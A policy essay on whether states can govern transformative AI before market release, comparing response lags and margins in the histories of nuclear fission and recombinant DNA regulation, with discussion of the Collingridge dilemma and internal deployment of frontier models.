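# Governing transformative AI before market release: how early states act on what scientists know

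## What is meant by governing a technology before it reaches the market?

Governing a technology before it reaches the market means that a public authority examines a product, or sets binding rules for its makers, before anyone can buy or download it. For example, a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. For most products, legislators respond only after firms have sold them and some harm has come to light. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, gives the example of cars, millions of which were on the road before anyone started to clean up their pollution.

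Artificial intelligence has made it matter again whether governments regulate a technology before or after its release. In 2023 the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI and its dangers. The second edition of that assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), found that most efforts to manage those dangers were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Whether governments could examine such systems before release depends on how long they have between a warning and a product, and on how much of that time they need. The only long records of how much time governments had and needed come from older technologies.

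Pre-market oversight is any official examination of a product before market release, even if the state has no power to stop the release. An approval regime is a stronger form of oversight in which selling the product is illegal until an authority allows it.

### Four dates and three intervals

Cases as different as a bomb and a petrol additive are easier to compare if we identify four dates in each. The years in the right-hand column are for a hypothetical product.

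| Date | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical awareness | Specialists have set out a credible way in which the technology could cause serious harm | Year 0 |
| State awareness | Someone has told an official or body with power to act about that danger | Year 2 |
| Market release | A company first sells the product or makes it openly available | Year 6 |
| Effective regulation | A binding rule is in force, and some body can check and enforce it | Year 9 |

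The response lag is the time from technical awareness to effective regulation, which is nine years in the example. The lead time is the time from technical awareness to market release, which is six years. The margin is the lead time minus the response lag: 6 − 9 = −3 years. A negative margin means that the product reached the market before effective regulation did. In the example, customers had the product for three years without an effective rule. If the rule had come into force in year 4, the margin would have been +2 years.

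Where A is the year of technical awareness, M the year of market release and R the year of effective regulation, the margin is (M − A) − (R − A), or M − R, so it does not depend on the date of the warning. If a historian finds that the first credible warning in the example came in year 4, the response lag falls from nine years to five and the lead time from six to two, but the margin is still −3. Arguments about who knew first therefore affect how slow a government looks, but not whether the rule came before the product.

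The response lag consists of the time it takes the state to learn of a risk and the time it then takes to act. In the example, the warning took two years to reach an official, and the government took seven more to act on it. These delays are different failures and need different remedies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures of detection from failures of action. Its example of a missed signal is the Morris Worm, a self-copying program that halted about a tenth of the early internet in 1988. No agency was watching for such a program because nobody had thought it plausible.

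The lead time can also be negative. In the 1950s, chemists worked out that car exhaust caused Los Angeles smog, but people had already been buying cars for half a century. No government could have written a smog rule before the first car was sold.

### Why each date is open to dispute

The table dates technical awareness from the first credible account of a mechanism, even if scientists still dispute it. In the early 1970s, some biologists thought the first gene-splicing experiments might release organisms that would spread catastrophically, and other biologists disagreed. Some physicists later raised the possibility that a new particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, which others called impossible. The table's definition lets in some false alarms, but waiting for agreement would give later dates and shorter response lags. The choice can matter a great deal. *Social Control of Technological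 Risks* dates the basic mechanism of climate change more than a century back, but dates scientific confirmation that the effect could be large to only two or three decades before politicians took it up.

It is similarly hard to say when a state is aware of something, because a government consists of many offices. A memo to a scientific adviser may never reach anyone who can sign an order, so the definition counts a state as aware only when a person or body with the power to act is aware.

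Scholars disagree about whether guidelines count as regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes codes of conduct among the instruments for controlling a hazard. In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that the AI ethics principles of the preceding years were not regulation, because nobody could enforce them. The birth of gene-edited babies supports Doezema and Frahm's view. The GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts that by 2018 scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet edit human embryos that would become children. One scientist did it anyway, and China made it a crime only afterwards.

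Dickinson (2026) raises the opposite challenge in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general law on negligence, defective products and deception already covers inventions that no legislator foresaw: "Fraud is still fraud." If such law counts as effective regulation, R comes before M for almost everything and nearly every margin is positive. But the courts Dickinson has in mind step in after someone has been injured and sued, and he wants legal restrictions to follow innovation in this way. Nobody checks the product beforehand. General liability may well deter careless firms, but it is not effective regulation as the table defines it.

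Market release may be the worst date for judging whether a technology was governed early, even though it seems the easiest to identify. The US government used fission weapons years before any company sold electricity from a reactor, so a rule for reactors could count as early even if it came after the technology had destroyed two cities. Similarly, a company can use an AI system internally without selling it to anyone. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace gaps in recent American and European rules to assumptions inherited from product law, including that danger comes from outside use and that duties begin at market entry. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, found that the legal term "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release.

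Governments also act in many ways that none of the four dates records. "State response" is the broad term, covering funding, secrecy, takeover, restriction and regulation. A government may respond to a warning by building the technology itself, as the United States did with the fission bomb. Only a binding rule ends the response lag, so a government can act very quickly in this way and still be slow to regulate.

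### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known explanation of why control comes late is from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can steer a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that by the time those effects are clear, control has become costly and slow. The 2025 paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

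The Collingridge dilemma has two causes. A young technology keeps changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have bought it and arranged their lives around it. Meanwhile, the firms that make it and the customers who depend on it come to have an interest in keeping it as it is. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether they fit the way research and industry now work together.

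The key assumption in Collingridge's account is that technical awareness of a harm arrives around the time the product is in wide use, or later. Where specialists described the harm before there was any product, officials have much less of an excuse from ignorance, and a long delay needs some other explanation. They still have a partial excuse, since they may not know how likely the harm is or which rule would prevent it.

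The dilemma does not always hold. Collingridge worked mainly from nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that later experience refutes the starkest version. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, through known pollutants or known uses of energy, and regulators can predict these harms without understanding the invention. Airliners and nuclear reactors fail in ways that are hard to foresee, but a limited number of competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection. Public funders can also control research by attaching conditions or stopping it.

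The same article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the danger depends on how people use a general tool, or where the technology is too loosely defined for rules to cover. It places artificial intelligence in the last group, which seems fair for AI as a whole. A single leading model seems more like a nuclear reactor, because it is easier to identify and few organisations can build one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

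Collingridge also thought the dilemma could be managed. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open so they never depend on one, to prefer designs that tolerate mistakes, and to watch for growing entrenchment. On this view, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a few huge, specialised plants.

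Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that late control would be expensive, and the evidence dilemma adds that the damage may already have happened by then.

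### The pacing problem, and whether law really trails

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the phrase "pacing problem" to mean that technology moves faster than its governance and regulation (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as a burden added to Collingridge's dilemma. The dilemma is that legislators don't know what to enact, whereas the pacing problem would make even a perfectly informed legislature late. The technology may also have changed by the time they act. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), observes that privacy rules often address a snapshot of a technology that has since changed.

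Dickinson explains why federal rulemaking is slow in the United States. An agency must produce cost-benefit and environmental analyses, pass executive review, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits, which its lawyers try to anticipate as they draft the rule. Administrative lawyers call the resulting delay ossification.

Dickinson does not conclude that law should speed up, and he offers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 as a caution. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into sensitive systems, but a 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine on the internet. By the 2000s employers could threaten staff with it for breaking office computer policies, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, similarly uses finance theory to argue that not passing an AI bill can itself have value. A long response lag therefore doesn't show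 by itself that the delay was a mistake. That depends on what people suffered in the meantime and whether an earlier rule would have been any good.

Doezema and Frahm make the more basic objection that governments helped to create the technology they now claim to be chasing. For this reason they call the "law-lag narrative", a phrase they take from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff, strikingly inaccurate. Their essay in The New Atlantis cites national AI strategies from 2017 onwards, British tax breaks for AI companies and a $140 million American programme for seven research institutes. Anh Nguyen of the University of Amsterdam, writing for the Australian university UTS (2026), makes the same argument about quantum technologies, where patents, export controls and government purchasing already determine who gets access although no market exists.

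The objection is correct about the lead time, which public money and patent law help to set. It applies less to the response lag, because a state can fund research and shape a technology from its first day without enforcing any protection for the public. If anything, public funding makes such a delay harder to excuse, since a government that paid for the research had an early chance to ask about its risks.

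### Transformative AI and the life of a model

Transformative AI means AI able to change society and the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from the possibility of a transition at least that large, taking years rather than generations. Because the definition depends on effects, nobody can confirm that a system qualifies on the day it is released. The term "frontier model" is more definite. It means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, whatever its effect on the economy.

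Winter and Bullock note that earlier technologies had decades between the fundamental breakthrough and wide use, while advances in AI come within months. If the invented product had gone on sale that quickly, in year 1 instead of year 6, and the rule had still come in year 9, the margin would have been −8, meaning that the rule came eight years after the product. Winter and Bullock propose that, before anyone knows which rules to write, governments build the staff, legal powers and flow of information they would need.

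Developers build a frontier model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. During pre-training, according to Bengio and colleagues, the model processes that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with testing until the model meets their specifications. They also add the surrounding software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests.

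A company may already be using a model itself before releasing it. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. They stress that such a system is already doing real work, sometimes without the refusals that customers encounter and with permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. Only some of these models are later released to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among those that seem to have been used inside their companies before release. Staff can keep retraining an internal model without declaring a new version, which makes it hard to say when a particular model came into existence.

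Next a company may open the model to selected partners. This restricted preview is not a market release, even if the partners pay, because nobody else can get the model. Public release usually means offering the model through a website or an interface that other firms' software can send requests to. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can still change or withdraw the model. Some developers also publish the weights, and anyone can then download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines. If a rule later restricts the model, nobody can recall those copies.

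## How quickly did governments act on nuclear fission?

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, which releases energy. If each split also frees more than one neutron, and those neutrons split further nuclei, the reaction can multiply. Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations both depend on this process, called a chain reaction.

The idea of the chain reaction came before the discovery of fission. In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent atomic scientist of the time, had dismissed industrial atomic power as "moonshine". *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that the remark irritated Szilard, and that within days he had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons and realised it might be used to make a bomb. He applied for a patent in 1934. British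 law allowed him to keep it secret only if he assigned it to the state, so he gave it to the Admiralty in 1936.

Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction looks too early to count as technical awareness, because a warning counts here only if it describes a credible mechanism. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard's patent depended on finding a reaction that took in one neutron and gave out more than one, and Szilard knew of none. He wanted to start looking with iridium, fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table, and no experiment supported his speculations. Wellerstein calls him half crank and half visionary, and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable.

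In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, fired neutrons at uranium and got an unexpected result. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus was splitting in two. This process, fission, supplied the mechanism for a neutron chain reaction. Only Szilard and one Soviet physicist had thought of such a reaction in the previous six years, but Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all worked it out within about a week of the news. Nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain the reaction until they were measured in the spring of 1939, so dating the warning to December 1938 puts it a few months too early.

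### The attempt to keep the results unpublished

Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, but Fermi disagreed. Fermi thought it was conservative to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume the worst and take precautions. Ord has seen the same confusion in discussions of AI safety, where developers use "conservative" to mean assuming slow progress and safety researchers use it to mean assuming fast progress.

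In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and the physicist Edward Teller met to decide whether to withhold their results. Fermi alone favoured publishing, but he agreed to hold back. Szilard also persuaded physicists in Britain and Denmark, but Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, which defeated the scheme. His team published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April, and the second paper reported enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed immediately.

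Szilard had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the material used in the second type of bomb. The silence about graphite may not have mattered, because Soviet physicists published correct figures in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who saw the names of well-known Americans vanish from the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

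These restrictions were voluntary and covered only publication. The biologists who called for a pause in gene-splicing in 1974 went further and asked colleagues to stop certain experiments.

### From Einstein's letter to a full programme

Governments heard about fission quickly. Aidinoff and Kaiser write in *We've Been Here Before* that scientists in at least five countries had realized a weapon might be possible and begun talking to officials before the leading theoretical paper on fission appeared on 1 September 1939. The table combines their dates with Ord's account of how much effort followed.

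| Country | First approach to officials, or first official step | Effort that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 1939 | Moderate from 1939, never a full programme |
| Britain | April 1939 | Moderate from 1940; sent scientists to the American project in 1943 |
| Japan | April 1939 | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers |
| United States | August 1939 (letter written), October 1939 (delivered) | Minor until September 1942, then far larger than anyone else's |
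| Soviet Union | About September 1939 | Low priority from 1941, moderate from 1943 with about 20 scientists, larger after Hiroshima |

The United States was slower to begin than most of the other governments, but it was the only one to build a bomb during the war. We can infer very little about what a government eventually did from how fast it first reacted.

The American warning was a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed and Szilard helped to write. According to the letter, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduces, a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs, though this was "much less certain" than the reaction itself. The letter added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The outbreak of war delayed delivery. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, handed the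 letter over on 11 October, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Eight days later Roosevelt wrote back that he had set up a committee. According to the US Department of Energy, he did so because he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon.

The United States government had therefore taken ten months to become aware of fission after its discovery, and it then did very little. Lyman Briggs, who ran a government standards laboratory, chaired the committee. The Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account of the project, traces the committee's first funds, $6,000 for materials, to a memorandum of February 1940.

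The British got further. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only "a pound or two" of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. They wrote to the government in secret, and it set up a committee codenamed MAUD. In July 1941 the committee reported that ten kilograms would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

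Briggs received the MAUD report and locked it in his safe without showing it to his committee. After weeks without a reply, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to Washington and found out what had happened, according to the Nuclear Museum. He took the case to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and it soon reached Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* shows that Bush had already received a draft through his London office in July, so the usual story that the report lay unread until Oliphant came is true only of Briggs's copy. Oliphant added pressure and, as a scientist, could answer questions.

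Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as he could on research but to come back before starting production. People often date the decision to build the bomb to this meeting, though Roosevelt had approved only research. An American committee confirmed the main British conclusions in November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and on 19 January 1942 Roosevelt returned Bush's papers with a handwritten "OK". The Army took charge of construction that summer. In September the Manhattan Project, as it was now called, received the highest priority for supplies, and General Leslie Groves, a forceful manager, took over. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and bombed Nagasaki three days later.

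Ord divides the six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb into roughly half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The government spent about $15 million in the minor period and $1.8 billion in the major one. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people and took 0.4% of national output. Even so, the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

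### What turned a warning into a commitment

The scientists who warned of a fission bomb in 1939 had no believable estimate of what building one would take. A French estimate that May put the uranium needed at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons back. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said that building a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. Even if President Roosevelt believed everything in Einstein's letter, he had no way to tell whether a bomb would take three years or thirty.

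The British MAUD committee estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. American uranium plants eventually cost more than forty times that, and the running cost of each uranium bomb was about seventy times the British figure. The American committee estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50–100 million, and in late 1942 Bush expected the entire project to cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost. All these estimates were far too low, but they made the bomb look like an ordinary, if expensive, wartime purchase. It seems quite possible that an accurate forecast in 1941 would have stopped the project.

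Fear of Germany made the work urgent. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve the uranium work until after the war, but when he heard the new case for a weapon in September 1941, he said "we must do it first" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014). Yet Germany was not really racing. The essay *Are you really in a race?* points out that the German leadership decided against a full programme in June 1942, because a bomb would come too late for the war and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money after that date. The essay concludes that the scientists' advocacy mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner, perhaps by a decade.

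Ord thinks that racing was still reasonable given what the scientists knew. Germany had discovered fission, started early and had the industry, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. This is fair for 1939 to 1941, but the later ignorance about the German programme is harder to defend. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and America made so little effort to spy on the programme until after the Normandy landings. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

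Someone also had to keep repeating the warning. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for meddling foreigners and give the first one to Oliphant. But persistence alone had got Szilard only a committee with $6,000. Oliphant's visit worked because his warning reached Bush, who had the authority to take fission research away from Briggs.

Historians disagree about how much credit Szilard deserves. Grace studied his efforts in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report*, he made several correct and important predictions, but his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His campaign against publication probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind for other reasons. His letter with Einstein led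 to Briggs's committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have arrived on the same date without the letter, because some other part of the government would soon have formed a similar committee. Ord, in contrast, gives Szilard the largest role in getting the US government involved at all. The spending figures support Wellerstein's view, because less than 1% of the money was spent in the period that the letter began. As Wellerstein acknowledges, the letter may still have kept a few physicists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

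### The state built the weapon first and made rules afterwards

Governments acted quickly on fission, but until 1946 almost everything they did was meant to produce a bomb or keep it secret, and none of it was effective regulation. Roosevelt reserved policy questions for a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss them. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been told the full surrender terms and given a chance to accept them. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman.

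The project did examine one catastrophic risk before its first test. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion could in theory start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the whole world. His colleagues redid the calculations and found that it could not happen. Ord gives them credit for checking, but secrecy ruled out external review, and the people who checked also wanted the bomb to work. He compares their analysis with the prediction for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos, which had designed the wartime bombs, predicted a yield of five megatons, and the explosion was three times as large. Ord suggests that a second team should have independently repeated the 1942 analysis, and that another should have been assigned to argue against going ahead.

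Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It transferred the bomb plants and laboratories from the War Department to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Whole categories of nuclear information became "born secret", or classified from the start until officials reviewed and released them. The government took a monopoly over fissile materials, the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, so private companies could not generate nuclear power. In 1954 Congress changed the law to let companies build and run reactors under licence from the Commission. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

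These dates give two very different results for the same technology. The table counts the 1946 Act as the first effective regulation. It treats the weapon's first use as its market release, because nobody ever sold the weapon.

| Interval | Warning dated to September 1933 | Warning dated to December 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Response lag, to August 1946 | About 13 years | Under 8 years |
| Lead time for nuclear power, to December 1957 | About 24 years | 19 years |
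| Margin for nuclear power | About +11 years | About +11 years |
| Margin for the weapon, from its first use in August 1945 | −1 year | −1 year |

If only the 1954 licensing law counts as proper regulation, the rule still came before the nuclear power station, with a margin of about +3 years, and the response lag was about 21 or 16 years. The weapon came before regulation on any reading. Even the figure of −1 makes the government's record look better than it was, because the 1946 Act restricted everyone except the government itself. The Commission made both the bombs and the rules, and no outside body could refuse it permission to build or test a bomb.

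The early rules for nuclear power grew out of the bomb program rather than foresight about reactor accidents. The US government already owned the plants and the fuel because it had built a bomb. Congress chose to keep them in public hands, so a company that wanted to sell nuclear electricity in 1950 had nowhere to get uranium.

Early control also caused problems. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe a classification system that grew so complicated that it cut off legitimate research and discouraged responsible private investment. Officials also used it against their critics, whose lawyers could not see the evidence because it was secret. The system did not stop the bomb from spreading, either. Soviet spies had already taken thousands of pages from the wartime project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

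### Why international control failed

Some of those involved saw early on that national control would not be enough. In 1944 Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright. In September 1945 Bush warned Truman of a secret arms race and urged him to share scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union, which he thought would learn it anyway.

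In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. A government committee drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control the raw materials and be the only body allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

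The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews two explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing hostility of the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the Soviet fear that the plan would make American dominance permanent. This is plausible because Soviet scientists would have had to stop short of a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Suspicion hardened in February 1946, just before negotiations began, when the public learned from a Soviet defector that spies had been inside the Manhattan Project.

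The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a narrower agreement, succeeded later. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty didn't require either superpower to disarm first, whereas the Baruch Plan could work only if one side gave up an advantage and the other trusted it to do so.

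### How well the case fits AI

Writers on AI policy often use the atomic bomb as a model. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives people a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, shows them failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These modest uses don't assume that governments will treat AI as they treated fission, and there are good reasons to think the timing will differ.

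The most obvious difference between fission and AI is who pays for development. The state funded the bomb, owned it and decided when anyone would use it. Private companies develop most advanced AI, for commercial reasons and largely with their own money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion in today's money and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Several participants complained that when Washington invokes the Manhattan Project, as it often does, it obscures that the US government is not the main builder of these systems. Without taking over AI development, the government cannot delay a commercial market as it did for nuclear energy until the 1950s.

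Fissile material also gave governments something physical to control. In a paper for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment notes that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and that inspectors can use physics to estimate how much of each is dangerous. Some people propose controlling AI in a similar way through computing chips. But nobody can say in advance how much computing makes a dangerous model, because data, training methods and design also matter. Chips do not give off radiation that would help inspectors find them, and a model's weights can be published, which has no nuclear equivalent.

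The war is another difference, and it affected both government action and calls for restrictions. Ord warns that without a world war there may be no comparable arms race, and treats the atomic bomb as a single account of a similar case, not a reliable guide. The war made $2 billion look affordable and let the Army take over a whole branch of physics in a few months. It also silenced the people most likely to ask for restrictions. A peacetime government would probably find it harder to act on that scale, but objections would probably reach it more easily.

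One of Ord's lessons does not depend on the war. Soviet agents obtained key ideas from the American and British programmes between about two months and two years after the breakthroughs, despite extraordinary security. Ord concludes that AI developers cannot plan to build a very powerful system first and work out its safety afterwards, because rivals would be close behind and leave them almost no time. He is cautious about this, since only the Soviet Union spied so well and it had unusual help from sympathisers. Still, a company with commercial security is unlikely to keep its secrets longer than Los Alamos did.

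Finally, the Atomic Energy Act passed within a year of Hiroshima, which had shown legislators everywhere, beyond dispute, that the technology worked and what it did to a city. Panda thinks AI may never have such a moment. It may instead improve step by step while companies and armies adopt it, much as electricity and aviation spread, and people outside the organisation that made a decisive advance might not recognise it for some time.

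## How did genetic engineering come under rules before it had products?

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up such DNA can make substances it never made before, such as human insulin. In the 1970s, some scientists feared that such a bacterium might also become dangerous.

Worry about genetic engineering began with an experiment in 1972, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the new DNA back into *E. coli*. According to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues and friends.

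A year later, at a 1973 research conference, Herbert Boyer described a method that made recombinant DNA far easier to produce and could combine DNA from any two organisms. People at the meeting were both excited and alarmed. They voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, asking for a group to examine the risks. The Academy set up a committee and put Berg in charge.

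In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's journal, asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the biologists feared that disease-causing bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless microbes might acquire genes that cause cancer. As far as Grace could establish, everyone observed the pause, so the biologists had more success than Szilard had with fission.

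The pause was partly meant to give time for a conference, which met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. Most participants were biologists, but some lawyers, journalists and officials also came. The organisers included new science in the programme because they thought the participants would get bored discussing only the risks. By some accounts the discussion was heated, and until the end the organisers expected no consensus. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and he voted against the organisers' final document.

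The conference recommended that scientists go ahead with most of the research under safeguards but hold off on some experiments. Grace therefore calls Asilomar the end of the pause, while the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay calls it an extension. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into official guidelines.

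### Containment in grades, enforced through grants

The guidelines required stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. Asilomar had proposed four levels of precaution, plus a class of experiments to put off. The levels ranged from little more than careful ordinary practice to a sealed laboratory of the kind built for the most lethal germs. The guidelines combined this physical containment with biological containment, which meant using weakened strains of *E. coli* that were expected to die outside the laboratory.

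Officials can adjust a scheme like this to new evidence without a new law. They can move an experiment up a level if it turns out to be more worrying than people thought, or down if it turns out to be harmless. Grace points out, however, that although scientists could have moved many experiments into the stricter classes, they could not easily have invented precautions stronger than the strictest ones they already had.

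NIH made following the guidelines a condition of its grants, so a university biologist who ignored them risked losing the laboratory's funding. Since NIH could also change the guidelines itself, they count as effective regulation for the scientists it funded, even though Congress never voted on them.

If technical awareness dates from the 1973 conference, the response lag was about three years. The US drug regulator approved the first product, human insulin made by bacteria, in October 1982. That gives a lead time of about nine years and a margin of about +6 years.

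### Private companies and the failed bills

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. One of these was Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976. Genentech developed the insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly sold it. The margin of +6 years is therefore the time between a rule for university scientists and a product made by firms that did not have to follow it.

Grace found that companies followed the guidelines anyway. Ignoring them would have exposed a firm to lawsuits if its bacteria made its neighbours ill, and might have led Congress to impose stricter rules. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced several bills that would have extended the guidelines to private laboratories. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, the evidence of danger was getting weaker, and none passed. According to Grace, no other federal regulation of recombinant DNA research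 followed.

Some towns went further than Congress. In June 1976, on the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on the experiments Harvard and MIT wanted to do there. The city set up a review board of mostly non-scientists and threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn to hear scientists explain their plans. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that required more than the NIH guidelines did, including regular laboratory inspections and a committee on biological hazards.

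| Rule taken as effective regulation | Whom it bound | Margin, to October 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, June 1976 | Scientists with NIH money | About +6 years |
| Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 | Anyone doing such work in one city | Between +5 and +6 years |
| Federal law covering companies | Everyone in the country | None: Congress never passed one |

Genetically engineered insulin, like any new drug, needed approval before a company could sell it in the United States, under laws older than genetic engineering. Those laws did more than Asilomar to protect the customers who bought it in the 1980s, since the guidelines protected people from accidents in laboratories.

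### Why the rules got weaker

The people at Asilomar expected their precautions to loosen as evidence came in. NIH did weaken the guidelines over the following years, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

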